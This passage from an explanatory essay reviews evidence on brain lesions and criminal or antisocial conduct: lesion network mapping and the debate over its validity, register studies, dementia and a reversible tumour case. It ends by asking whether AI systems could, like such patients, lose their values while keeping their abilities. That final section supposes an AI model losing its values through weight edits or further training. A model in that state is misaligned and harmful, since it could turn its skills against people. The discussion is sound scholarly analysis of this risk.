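
So having one intact side of the brain does not always protect a person. One man with right-sided damage had been a test driver for ten years. After a stroke, he felt compelled to "borrow" cars and took about 100 of them over the years.

Among men with one-sided damage, the right side was affected three times as often as the left. The reviewers suggest that men depend mainly on the right hemisphere for social conduct, and that women depend on both more evenly. But only four women had one-sided damage, too few to show anything about women. The figures for men leave out those with the same damage who behave normally, because the review started with people who had become antisocial. The reviewers recommend starting from the lesions next time. They also note that men are about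 three times as likely as women to suffer a traumatic brain injury, which may help explain why 67 of the 85 were men.

The review also uses "sociopathy" loosely. The only woman with damage confined to the right side was a retired secretary who became depressed, anxious, dependent and tactless after a stroke, which is very different from Charles Whitman's mass shooting. The review includes all six vmPFC patients from the 2007 dilemma study, and their entries list weak empathy and weak guilt but no antisocial acts. It also includes EVR, J.P., B.W. and the two young adults from the 1999 study, so it overlaps heavily with the single-case evidence.

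### How lesion network mapping works

A lesion can also disturb healthy regions that used to receive signals from the lost tissue, so lesions in different places might cause the same symptom by disturbing the same distant region. Researchers introduced lesion network mapping in 2015 to look for such a region.

The researcher first traces each patient's lesion onto a standard template of the brain, often from a picture in an old case report. The next step uses scans of healthy people, typically 1,000 of them, who lay in a scanner without doing any task. For every small cube of the brain, a computer works out how closely its activity rises and falls with activity at the site of the lesion. If the match is strong enough, the cube counts as connected to that site. ("Connected" is a statistical term here, and there may be no nerve fibres running directly between the two.) This gives one map per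 patient. The researcher then lays the maps on top of each other and works out, for each region, what share of the lesions connect to it:

share for region j = (c₁ⱼ + c₂ⱼ + … + c_Nⱼ) / N

N is the number of patients, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the site of patient i's lesion normally connects to region j and 0 if not. Some versions average connection strengths instead of ones and zeros.

Suppose a brain has only three regions, A, B and C. A and B aren't connected to each other, but both are connected to C, and every region counts as connected to itself. Ten people have become antisocial after brain damage, five after losing A and five after losing B. Only the five lesions in A are connected to A, which is 50% of the total. The figure for B is also 50%. But all ten lesions are connected to C, although C is intact in everyone. A researcher might conclude that C is the region that matters for conduct, and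 that losing either A or B stops C from working properly.

### A shared network for criminal behaviour

In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (2018), Darby, Horn and colleagues applied the method to 17 people from the medical literature whose crimes had a clear link in time to a brain lesion. Fifteen had no history of crime before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve had committed violent crimes, such as assault, rape or murder.

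Of the 17 lesions, nine were on the inner surface or the underside of the frontal lobes, and six were in the temporal lobes. One was higher up on the inner frontal surface, and one affected part of the frontal underside and the ventral striatum, a deeper structure involved in reward. At least seven did not reach the vmPFC or the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex.

Yet all 17 sites normally connect to the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes, and 16 connect to the vmPFC. Their connections differed from those of 63 lesions that had caused four other neurological syndromes. Darby and colleagues found no difference in connections between the seven lesions acquired before age 18 and the ten acquired later. This small sample therefore shows no sign that early damage affects conduct by disturbing a different network from the one later damage disturbs.

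To work out what the network does, Darby and colleagues compared it with regions that earlier scanning studies had found to be active during various tasks. It matched regions for moral decisions, for judging what options are worth and for working out what other people think. It did not match regions for cognitive control, which includes overriding a habit or impulse to pursue a goal. Nor did it match regions for empathy, which is surprising because most of the vmPFC patients in the 2007 study had little empathy. But the researchers found the empathy regions through an automated search for studies that use the word, so this was a weak test of whether the 17 offenders lacked empathy.

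Nobody scanned or tested the 17 people for this study, so their orbitofrontal cortex and moral judgment may have been normal. Most of the evidence also comes from the seven lesions outside the frontal target. A lesion in the orbitofrontal cortex is bound to connect to it, because activity in a region always matches itself.

The researchers then repeated the analysis on 23 people whose lesions were less certainly linked to their crimes. Doctors had found 20 of these lesions by chance in people already in prison. The results were nearly identical, and all 23 lesion sites were connected to the orbitofrontal cortex.

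*The origins of evil* (2022) reanalysed the original 17 lesions, using scans of people doing tasks, instead of resting, to find out which regions are active together. The maps for the individual lesions overlapped only weakly, by 29.4% at most, so the appearance of a single network may depend on the kind of scan. All of these analyses also rely on published case reports, which are biased because doctors tend to write them only when a lesion seems to explain the behaviour, as an expert told the Science Media Centre.

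### Damage to the fibres between regions

Frontal and temporal lesions might have similar effects for the simpler reason that they cut the same bundle of nerve fibres. This bundle, the uncinate fasciculus, connects the front of the temporal lobe to the orbitofrontal cortex and vmPFC. According to de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues, most of the lesions in their review could have destroyed or pressed on this bundle or others near it.

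In 2025 Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues examined which fibre bundles would have been damaged by the lesions of people with new criminal behaviour. The right uncinate fasciculus had the most consistent link with crime, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Injury Could Explain Sudden Criminal Behavior*. This fits the excess of right-sided damage among men in the review, and it would explain how someone with an intact vmPFC could behave like someone who has lost theirs. The operations on macaques seem to have cut passing fibres as well, so lesions in people could plausibly do the same.

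But the researchers located the damage with a general map of the brain's wiring, which may not match each patient's. The regions where the bundle ends could also matter themselves, and a tumour at the tip of the temporal lobe may destroy both the end of the bundle and the cells it connects to.

### Aggression and crime

*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied 61 published cases of people who became aggressive, angry or irritable after a brain lesion. These lesions had less in common than those in earlier studies of this kind, so the researchers used a computer to sort them by how similar their connections were, which produced two groups. The 47 lesions in the larger group mostly connected to the vmPFC, the orbitofrontal cortex and parts of the temporal lobes. The 14 in the smaller group mostly connected to the anterior cingulate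 cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

Thirty of the 61 people had committed a crime, and 25 of those 30 were in the vmPFC group. This is weak support for the earlier network, because the vmPFC group contained 77% of all the patients. About 23 of the 30 would be expected in that group even if crime had nothing to do with the grouping. In the vmPFC group, 53% had committed a crime, compared with 36% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 14 people in the smaller group.

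Darby and colleagues had already included 29 of these 61 patients in their own study. Eleven of the 61 qualified only because their crimes were violent, since the original reports did not describe their behaviour. The later study therefore adds little independent evidence that the vmPFC network is linked to crime.

There may not be one network for all harmful behaviour. Miller and colleagues compared their two groups with an aggression network from 182 other people with head injuries. The smaller group's network resembled it fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.55 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match), while the vmPFC group's correlation was only 0.16. Yet two raters who read the case descriptions without knowing who was in which group found no behaviour that clearly set the groups apart. Perhaps damage to either network can make a person aggressive, or perhaps the case reports lacked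 the detail to reveal a difference.

### Does every condition produce the same map?

In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that lesion network mapping produces nearly the same map whatever condition researchers study, which could undermine most of these results.

In December 2024, Van den Heuvel was trying the method on schizophrenia when he noticed that a published map for psychosis looked like the maps for addiction and depression. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that he then found much the same map in papers on migraine, insomnia and vertigo. Some overlap made sense to him, because people with schizophrenia are more likely than average to smoke, but he knew of no link between psychosis and migraine. VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026)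 reports that his team went on to examine more than 200 studies. When the team ran the method on randomly placed lesions, it produced essentially the same map.

The brain with three regions shows how this can happen. Suppose that researchers also use it to study migraine and a third condition, with ten patients each:

| Where the lesions are | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
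| Antisocial conduct: 5 in A, 5 in B | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Migraine: 4 in A, 3 in B, 3 in C | 70% | 60% | 100% |
| Third condition: 9 in A, 1 in B | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Random places, on average | 67% | 67% | 100% |

C ranks first every time because it connects to everything. Any set of lesions would have produced the 100% found for antisocial conduct, so that figure doesn't show a specific link between C and antisocial conduct.

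The formula has the same weakness. The patients contribute only the sites of their lesions, and the connections come from the same healthy brains in every study. As a researcher adds more lesions in more places, the result gets closer to the average pattern of connections in a healthy brain. That average is highest in hubs, regions with strong connections to many others.

If this is right, it means little that all 17 lesions connect to the orbitofrontal cortex. The 23 further cases add little either, since a method that gives everyone the same map will always seem to replicate. The close match is slightly suspicious because some of the lesions that doctors found by chance in prisoners may have had nothing to do with crime, yet they produced almost the same map as the lesions with a clear link to it.

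The network for criminal behaviour isn't simply a copy of the usual map, which counts in its favour. It centres on the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes, whereas The Transmitter lists the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the frontal cortex as the areas that keep turning up. However, healthy brain activity has more than one large-scale pattern, and the method might just be reproducing a different one.

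### Specificity tests

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard Medical School posted a reply in February 2026. Fox helped develop the method and worked on the 2018 crime study. As Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, the two reanalysed their own data and concluded that the maps do differ between conditions. Their main objection is that the critics left out specificity testing, in which researchers compare the lesions behind one symptom with lesions behind other symptoms and keep only the connections that differ.

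In the imaginary brain, C would fail a specificity test because its share is 100% for every condition. Region A would stand out for the third condition, at 90%, compared with 67% for random lesions. So the maps can contain information about a condition even when they all have the same peak, and Siddiqi and Fox seem to be right on this point.

But A stands out only because nine of the ten patients lost it, and an ordinary comparison of their lesions would have shown that. Lesion network mapping was appealing because it could identify a region like C, which none of the lesions touch. In a real brain, such a region could still pass the test if the lesions that cause other symptoms are mostly not connected to it.

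Van den Heuvel does not think extra tests solve the problem, because every network still comes from one set of healthy connections. Luca Cocchi, who worked on the critique, told The Transmitter that the method is "probably not salvageable". František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who was not involved, takes a middle position, since the maps are very similar but not identical. He also points to a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict stroke patients' problems from their lesions. Aaron Boes, who helped to develop the method and led the study of B.W., agrees that the method can produce false positives, but says that well-matched comparison groups can deal with them.

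Janine Bijsterbosch of Washington University in St. Louis, who reviewed the critique for the journal, told Askham that the similarity between maps is greater than researchers might have expected. Her own team also found that maps for unrelated conditions converge, and she thinks the pattern they share may itself be worth studying.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, tried to settle the matter with a stricter test. They moved each set of lesions to random places in the brain 10,000 times, keeping their sizes, shapes and amount of overlap. A region counted only if more of the real lesions connected to it than chance would produce at that spot, so hubs needed more connected lesions to pass. The test linked lesions that impair vision to the visual cortex, and lesions that cause memory loss to the hippocampus and other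 regions. No region passed for migraine, although the data covered only 11 sites. None passed for made-up lesions or for a mixture of lesions from different conditions either, as should happen if the test works.

The method can therefore find something real, at least for some conditions, though Cui and colleagues did not test criminal behaviour. The 2018 study tested specificity against 63 comparison lesions, and Miller and colleagues have since compared all 40 lesions from that study with 716 lesions that caused 22 other syndromes. A network much like the one for their vmPFC group still stood out. This is the best evidence that the crime network is more than a product of the method.

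Comparing the crime lesions with a large pool of lesions from unrelated conditions is not conclusive. As Cui and colleagues point out, such a pool is close to a random scatter, so the comparison shows mainly that the crime lesions do not occur just anywhere. A comparison with closely related conditions would be more informative. Of the 22 syndromes, confabulation, in which people sincerely describe events that never happened, had the lesions that most resembled the vmPFC group's network. Part of the network may therefore have more to do with memory, or with checking one's own thoughts, than with how a person treats others. Comparing offenders with people who have similar frontal damage but behave normally would test this more directly.

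### What does not depend on the maps

If van den Heuvel and colleagues are right, the claim that lesions behind criminal behaviour share one network loses its main support. So does the claim that this network handles moral decisions and the value of options but not cognitive control, because Darby and colleagues based it on the same connections.

The lesion locations are unaffected because they come from images of the patients' own brains. The vmPFC and the orbitofrontal cortex are still the most common site of damage in the 17 offenders, and at least seven of them have lesions elsewhere. Damage to one side of the brain was still enough in 37 of the 85 people in the review. The experiments on moral dilemmas and on working for a stranger are also unaffected, because they compared groups of patients directly.

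The critique does not apply directly to the uncinate fasciculus result, because that result concerns physical fibres. But the result also relies on a general map of the brain, and lesions are more likely to hit a large bundle by chance than a small one, so it too needs a comparison with randomly placed lesions.

Moral conduct, then, does not depend on the vmPFC alone. That conclusion holds without the network maps, which were meant to explain why damage elsewhere can have similar effects. Researchers could test that explanation by scanning people who became antisocial after temporal lobe damage. If the intact vmPFC worked abnormally in most of them, but not in people with similar damage and normal conduct, that would be good evidence for a shared network. If it worked normally, the temporal lobe probably makes a separate contribution.

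## How often damage changes conduct, and whether it reverses

People who behave normally after frontal lobe damage rarely appear in medical journals, because doctors are more likely to write about a patient who starts stealing cars after a stroke than one who goes back to work. Miller and colleagues found most of their 61 cases by searching a medical database for reports of aggression after a brain lesion, which left out everyone who had a similar lesion and stayed calm. Collections like this can help show where the damage tends to be when conduct changes, but they can't show how often damage changes conduct, or therefore how fragile values are.

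### Offenders with injuries and injured people who offend

Studies of offenders often find a lot of brain injury. Estimates cited by Blaabæk, Vigild and colleagues (2024), in *Mild Traumatic Brain Injury and Criminal Charges and Convictions*, suggest that between 30% and 70% of young offenders have had a mild head injury. This sounds as if head injuries often lead to crime, but it doesn't follow. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a city of 100,000 men:

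| Invented numbers | Offended | Did not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head injury | 600 | 29,400 | 30,000 |
| No head injury | 400 | 69,600 | 70,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,000 offenders, 60% have had a head injury. But only 600 of the 30,000 injured men have offended, which is 2%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(offends, given injury) = P(injury, given offends) × P(offends) / P(injury) = 0.60 × 0.01 / 0.30 = 0.02

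The injured men are still 3.5 times as likely to offend as the others, whose rate is about 0.57%. So the injury could have a large effect even though 98% of injured men never offend. If doctors publish reports on 20 of the 600 injured offenders and on none of the 29,400 injured men who never offend, every injured man in the journals will be an offender.

The way offenders are selected for a study can distort the figures further. *Traumatic Brain Injury and Related Antisocial Behavioral Outcomes* cites a finding that 64.5% of murderers in one study had signs of frontal lobe dysfunction. *Neuropsychiatry of frontal lobe dysfunction in violent and criminal behaviour*, a critical review, gives the same percentage for a study of 31 people facing murder charges. Their lawyers had sent them for examination in the hope of a lighter sentence, and presumably picked the clients who seemed most likely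 to have something wrong with them.

Michael Fox, who worked on the study of 17 mapped offenders, acknowledged in Harvard University's *Mapping brain lesions for clues to criminal behavior* that nobody yet knew what percentage of people with lesions in the network would commit crimes. To find out, researchers have to start with people who have the damage and look at how they behave.

### Soldiers with head wounds

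Grafman, Schwab and colleagues (1996), in *Frontal lobe injuries, violence, and aggression*, compared 279 American veterans who had suffered penetrating head wounds in Vietnam with 57 who had served there without a head injury. More than ten years after their service, a relative or friend of each man, usually his wife, filled in a questionnaire with 15 items about aggression, ranging from getting annoyed easily to threatening to injure people.

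Men with damage confined to the inner surface or the underside of the frontal lobes scored higher than both the uninjured men and men with wounds elsewhere in the brain. The total amount of lost tissue made no difference, which suggests that the location of a wound matters more than its size. Damage confined to the front of the temporal lobe did not raise the score. This is some evidence against the idea that this area contributes separately, but only 13 men had such damage.

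Most of the aggression was verbal. Relatives of up to 60% of the patients reported mild signs such as getting annoyed easily. According to the critical review, about 14% of the men with damage only in the frontal lobes got into fights or damaged property, compared with about 4% of the uninjured men. On a stricter score, which counted only what a man did "almost always", the men with frontal damage no longer differed reliably from men with wounds elsewhere. The frontal groups were small, though, with 20 men whose damage was confined to the inner surface of the lobes and 14 whose damage was confined to the underside.

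War wounds have an advantage over road accidents as evidence, because a soldier's temperament probably affects his chance of being hit by shrapnel less than a driver's temperament affects his chance of crashing. The groups also had similar scores on intelligence tests the army gave them before they went to Vietnam. But according to the critical review, Grafman and colleagues did not report the men's earlier aggression, alcohol and drug use, or economic circumstances. Any of these might explain part of the difference.

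Older studies of soldiers found even less crime. Of 144 British veterans of the Second World War with penetrating head injuries, five had committed crimes or misdemeanours. All five had damage only in the frontal lobes. In a similar Finnish study, fewer than 5% of the men with frontal injuries had a criminal conviction, and only one man had committed a violent offence.

### Head injury and crime in national registers

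Scandinavian countries keep records that let researchers follow almost everyone who goes to hospital with a head injury. *Risk of Violent Crime in Individuals with Epilepsy and Traumatic Brain Injury* (Fazel, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 2011) used Swedish records from 1973 to 2009 to study 22,914 people with brain injuries more serious than concussion. It counted only convictions after the injury. Researchers in Denmark and New Zealand later did similar studies of mild injuries.

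| Injury | What the researchers counted | Injured people | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, more serious than concussion | People with a violent conviction | 8.8% | 3.0% of people of the same age and sex |
| Sweden, injured people with an uninjured sibling | People with a violent conviction | 8.6% | 4.2% of the siblings |
| Denmark, mild injury before age ten | People charged with a crime at 15 to 20 | 8.4% | 6.3% of people without the injury |
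| New Zealand, one mild injury after age 16 | Violent charges per person over ten years | 0.26 | 0.21 for people who had broken a leg |

People who get head injuries are not a random sample. Some grow up in poor or violent homes, which could lead to both injuries and crime. Comparing injured people with their full siblings reduces this problem, because full siblings share about half their genes and usually most of their upbringing. In Sweden, the odds of a violent conviction were 3.3 times as high for injured people as for the general population, after adjustment for income, marital status and immigration. Compared with their own siblings, the odds were 2.0 times as high.

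About 86 of every 1,000 injured people are later convicted of a violent crime. If the remaining difference is entirely due to the injury, about 42 of those 86 would have been convicted anyway, and the injury accounts for the other 44. But 44 is probably too high, because siblings also differ in temperament, and the more reckless one may be more likely both to crash a car and to start a fight.

Alcohol is harder to adjust for. When Fazel and colleagues also adjusted for drug and alcohol abuse, the ratio for injured people compared with the general population fell from 3.3 to 2.3. Heavy drinkers fall over and get into fights, so some adjustment is clearly right. But some people may start drinking because of their injury, and for them the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

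The Swedish figures for concussion are another reason for caution. Of 266,709 people who had only had a concussion, 7.9% were later convicted of a violent crime, compared with 8.8% of people with worse injuries. If brain damage were the main reason for the higher rate, a far milder injury should have had a much smaller effect. The two groups were not matched for age or sex, but the figures suggest that much of the link comes from who gets injured.

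Blaabæk and colleagues followed 343,027 people in Denmark. Those with a mild head injury before the age of ten had 1.26 times the odds of a criminal charge in adolescence, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as parents' education. The link disappeared when they compared siblings, with an odds ratio of 0.97. The ratio for twins was 0.94, but there were so few twins that the true figure could be well above or below 1.

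*Mild traumatic brain injury increases engagement in criminal behaviour 10 years later* (Theadom, Meehan and colleagues, 2023) found that adults who had one mild head injury later faced slightly more violent charges than adults who had broken a leg, but not reliably more charges overall. The study compared 6,606 New Zealanders with a head injury to 15,771 with a broken leg, since people who break legs may be equally accident-prone. It also matched the groups for neighbourhood poverty and for earlier offences, which matter a lot because 28% of the head-injury group had faced a court charge before the injury. The researchers had no data on alcohol, drugs or mental health and did not compare siblings, so the Danish result is probably the better guide to mild injuries.

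### Focal and diffuse injuries

None of these register studies isolates damage to the vmPFC. A blow to the head usually does diffuse damage, and even the injuries that the Swedish records call focal could be anywhere in the brain. Of 2,039 people with focal injuries, 8.9% were later convicted of a violent crime, compared with 7.2% of people with brain swelling or diffuse injuries and 7.1% of those with bleeding around the brain. The difference is small, but vmPFC damage may well have a larger effect than the average focal injury.

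The Swedish records also seem to contradict the idea that early damage is worse, since 6.7% of people injured before 16 later got a violent conviction, against 9.4% of those injured at 16 or older. But the older group probably includes more people who got hurt while drunk or fighting. Testing the idea properly would take a register of childhood vmPFC lesions, which are very rare.

Convictions are also a crude sign of changed values. They would miss someone like EVR, who ruined himself and disappointed almost everyone who relied on him, but would not have appeared in a count of violent crimes. In the study by Barrash and colleagues, relatives described marked changes in all seven patients with vmPFC damage on both sides. The evidence therefore fits the view that large vmPFC lesions often change how people behave at home and at work, but seldom make them violent criminals.

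### Crime in dementia

Frontotemporal dementia has a much stronger link with crime than head injury does. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues, 2019) uses the medical records of 220 Swedish patients whose diagnosis was confirmed after death. Of the 119 with frontotemporal dementia, 42.0% had done something criminal during the illness, compared with 14.9% of the 101 with Alzheimer's disease. The most common offences in the frontotemporal group included traffic violations and theft, and most of those who offended did so more than once. Several could say, when asked, that what they were doing was wrong, but they made excuses and carried on. EVR showed much the same gap between his answers and his conduct.

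Both the difference between the two diseases and a difference within the frontotemporal group suggest that the location of the damage matters. Among frontotemporal patients with abnormal deposits of the protein tau, 13.6% had committed crimes, compared with 58.7% of the others. Liljegren and colleagues think the reason may be where the disease spreads, not the protein itself. Many of the patients with tau deposits had forms of the disease that mainly affect structures near the middle of the brain, including the brainstem, while the other forms damage the frontal and temporal cortex more.

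However, the researchers knew each patient's diagnosis when they read the records, and "criminal" included acts that could have led to legal trouble but did not. Only 15.1% of the frontotemporal patients and 2.0% of the Alzheimer's patients had contact with the police because of a crime.

The same problem affects *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025), which combined 14 studies covering 236,360 people. On average, 52.8% of people with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia showed "criminal risk behaviour", against 12.3% of people with Alzheimer's disease. Some of the studies counted only police records, while others included acts such as urinating in public, so the percentages depend heavily on what counts as a crime. The ranking of the diseases is fairly secure, because it also held when the researchers compared diseases within the same studies.

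Police records give a lower figure. *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline* (Ginters, Talaslahti and colleagues, 2025) checked the national police register for 92,189 Finnish dementia patients, covering the four years before and four years after diagnosis. Of the 1,059 with frontotemporal dementia, 899 (85%) had no recorded crime in either period, and 22 had one only after diagnosis. Among people with Alzheimer's disease, 94% had none. Most of the offences were minor, such as traffic and property crimes.

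Earlier conduct was a strong predictor here too. Frontotemporal patients with a recorded crime before diagnosis committed about four times as many crimes afterwards as those without one. But the disease often begins years before a doctor recognises it, so it may have caused the earlier crimes as well. An earlier crime therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a patient had always been inclined to break the law.

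Of the 138 frontotemporal patients with a crime before diagnosis, 116 had none in the following four years. The disease only gets worse, so these patients had not recovered. Some died, and others probably had fewer opportunities to offend because they became too ill, moved into care or lost their driving licences.

### A tumour that came back

In 2003, Burns and Swerdlow described the best-known case of reversal, a 40-year-old man who developed a sexual interest in children while a tumour was growing in his right orbitofrontal cortex. His sexual offending stopped when surgeons removed the tumour, and it returned when the tumour grew back.

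This is stronger evidence than an ordinary case report because the man serves as his own comparison. If a man starts offending at forty and doctors then find a tumour, the timing might be a coincidence. Coincidence is much less likely if his conduct also improves when the tumour is gone and worsens when it returns. His upbringing and temperament can't explain the pattern, because they stayed the same throughout.

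*Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues, 2021) lists his moral reasoning as spared. It also lists symptoms unrelated to morality, such as poor balance, incontinence and illegible handwriting, so the tumour was disturbing more than his sexual behaviour. His medicines included medroxyprogesterone acetate, a hormone drug that doctors sometimes use to reduce sex drive. The drug could have contributed to an improvement, but it would not explain why the behaviour returned along with the tumour.

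The case also suggests that the tumour had not destroyed his values, because he did not need years of moral education after the operation, as a child would. The simplest explanation is that whatever had restrained him before the illness was still there, but the tumour had stopped it from working. A tumour can press on tissue without killing it, but EVR lost the tissue itself, and his conduct had not recovered eight years later. Whether a change reverses may therefore depend largely on whether the cells survive.

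How often treatment helps is unknown, because the same selection problem applies. Doctors are more likely to publish a dramatic recovery than an operation that changed nothing. Scarpazza and colleagues collected 19 cases of people who developed a sexual interest in children after a neurological illness. They write that the behaviour recedes once doctors treat the illness, but they cite only two reports for this, and several of the 19 had dementia, which has no cure. Two of the 17 mapped offenders also stopped offending after treatment, but their cases came from published reports too.

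Damage to a brain region does not always change behaviour in the same direction, and occasionally conduct improves. The critical review mentions a report of two adults who became less impulsive and less antisocial after a frontal injury, and K.M.'s relatives said much the same of him after his operation.

### How the rest of the brain compensates

When brain tissue is permanently lost, other parts of the brain may take over some of its work, the obvious candidate being the undamaged side. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients with vmPFC damage have no significant trouble learning which choice to make when it always brings the same reward. When a choice is rewarded only some of the time, the results are inconsistent, and it may take damage on both sides to impair learning reliably. Deeper structures such as the ventral striatum might also help keep people's choices fairly sensible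 after vmPFC damage.

Damage to only one side of the brain can change a person's conduct, as the review of 85 antisocial patients showed. But nobody has counted the people with one-sided damage whose conduct never changed, and there may be many more of them.

In theory, the brain should compensate more easily for a slow-growing tumour than for a stroke. If this is true of social behaviour, people who lose part of the vmPFC in tumour surgery should behave better than people who lose the same part in a stroke. The comparison that found no difference between causes of frontal damage doesn't settle this, because it used standard tests, which patients like EVR can pass. EVR's tumour was large by the time doctors found it, so it had probably been growing for a long time, but his conduct still changed.

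Compensation may also take years, as Gage's later working life suggests. Relatives of the Vietnam veterans filled in their questionnaires more than a decade after the wounds, so a man who was violent for two years and then recovered would have counted as unaggressive. The study therefore shows how common lasting aggression was, and temporary changes may be more common.

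## Whether findings from lesions carry over to artificial networks

If an AI system changed as some patients do after brain damage, it might keep its skill at chemistry or programming but lose whatever had stopped it from using that skill to hurt people. The argument from brains to machines has four steps:

1. Brain damage can change a person's moral conduct and spare their intelligence.
2. Moral conduct and intelligence therefore depend partly on different parts of the brain.
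3. A trained network may separate them too.
4. So a network could lose its values and keep its abilities.

All four steps are open to doubt.

### Does intelligence really survive?

EVR and similar patients have normal IQs, but the tests may have missed what the patients lost. Psychologists distinguish stored knowledge, such as vocabulary, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* describes the objection that older tests measured too little fluid intelligence to detect the effects of frontal damage. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on a test of fluid intelligence, or about 7 points on an IQ scale. But the meta-analysis also cites a study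 that found no link between frontal damage and a standard test of reasoning about patterns.

A loss of fluid intelligence doesn't seem to explain the social problems, though. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2013), in *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia*, describe earlier work in which they adjusted frontal patients' scores for general intelligence. Differences in intelligence fully explained the patients' poor results in card sorting and verbal fluency, but not in social cognition or multitasking. So these patients may have lost some intelligence, but they had also lost something else. The argument can still hold if some intelligence was lost, because a model that lost a little ability and most of its values would still be dangerous.

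### Does separate loss mean separate parts?

Decent conduct might just be a harder task than reasoning, unless some patients show the opposite pattern, with impaired intelligence but intact conduct. Alzheimer's disease comes fairly close, since patients usually keep their aversion to harming others as their reasoning declines. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* also cites studies that link lower intelligence scores to damage in the left frontal and parietal lobes and the fibres beneath them, but those studies were about intelligence and don't show how the patients treated other people.

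Even a perfect double dissociation would not show that each ability has its own part. Jonas and Kording lesioned a chip that ran video games. Different games had different critical transistors, yet all the games used the same adders and memory registers. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as adding the same two numbers. A moral decision, like a video game, involves many operations at once.

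This is a serious problem for explaining how values work, but a smaller one for the argument that a network could lose them. Removing the right transistor breaks one game and leaves the others running, even though no part of the chip is devoted to that game. Likewise, a network could lose its values and keep its abilities even if no part of it is devoted to values.

### Does a trained network separate them?

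Some evidence suggests that language models do not have separate parts for morality. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes earlier findings that moral information appears in nearly all of a model's layers. In models with many sub-networks called experts, no expert specialises in it. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found that models use the same attention heads to judge a theft, a risky shortcut and a rude remark.

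But two functions can share every neuron and still be separable. In a network with two neurons, whose activations are x and y, one task might need the sum, x + y, and another the difference, x − y. If the activations are 5 and 3, the right answers are 8 and 2. Silencing the first neuron changes the answers to 3 and −3, and silencing the second changes them to 5 and 5, so either lesion ruins both tasks. A researcher could instead erase the direction in which both activations rise together. The activations would become 1 and −1, which ruins the first task by making the sum 0 but spares the second because the difference is still 2.

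Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied small networks that had learned 11 simple cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, ablating individual neurons gave a score of 0 on their index of double dissociation, while ablating the right combinations of activations gave a score of 0.47.

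The two tasks shared no computations, whereas behaving decently and reasoning well probably share many. For language models, Saha and colleagues used a weaker test, which checked whether sentences with similar grammar or similar meanings ended up close together in different sets of directions. Their results show that a separation can be invisible at the level of neurons, but they do not show that values and abilities are separate.

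An edit to a model can erase a single direction in its activations, whereas a stroke kills whatever cells are in its path. In principle, a model could therefore lose its values with less damage to its other abilities than any patient has suffered. But a model's weights don't deteriorate on their own. Somebody has to change them, either to remove the values deliberately or in the course of further training. Lesion studies don't show how easily such changes would remove a model's values.

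### The independence of intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which almost any such pairing is possible in any environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in at least one environment. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes from the thesis that an AI system will not automatically acquire good goals as it gets smarter.

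In this debate, intelligence means how effectively an agent achieves its goals, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explains. By that standard, EVR's intelligence had fallen despite his high IQ, because he managed his own affairs so badly. He is therefore a weaker real-life example than his IQ and changed conduct suggest.

The multitasking tests also support this conclusion. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* describes them as measuring the ability to choose higher goals and keep them in mind while handling smaller ones. Someone who does badly on them is worse at pursuing goals in general, which is different from being effective at pursuing a bad goal.

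The patients who squeezed a handle for money are a better example, because their concern for a stranger had changed more than their ability to get what they wanted. But the change was moderate, and they still had ordinary human goals. Bostrom's thesis also covers minds that care only about counting grains of sand, and no lesion has produced such a mind.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects the separation of intelligence and values as unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence has values built in, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The two young adults injured in infancy are evidence against one version of this claim, because they developed normal intelligence without normal moral reasoning. But they presumably still felt hunger and pain and wanted things for themselves, so their cases don't show that intelligence can develop without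 any values.

### Would vulnerability make AI kinder?

Antonio Damasio, one of the two researchers who first described EVR, thinks AI systems need something like feelings. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente et al., 2023), he and colleagues including the psychologist Jonas Kaplan argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising and performing emotions and has neglected feeling them. They think this encourages sociopathic behaviour, because a sociopath can also work out what others feel without sharing it.

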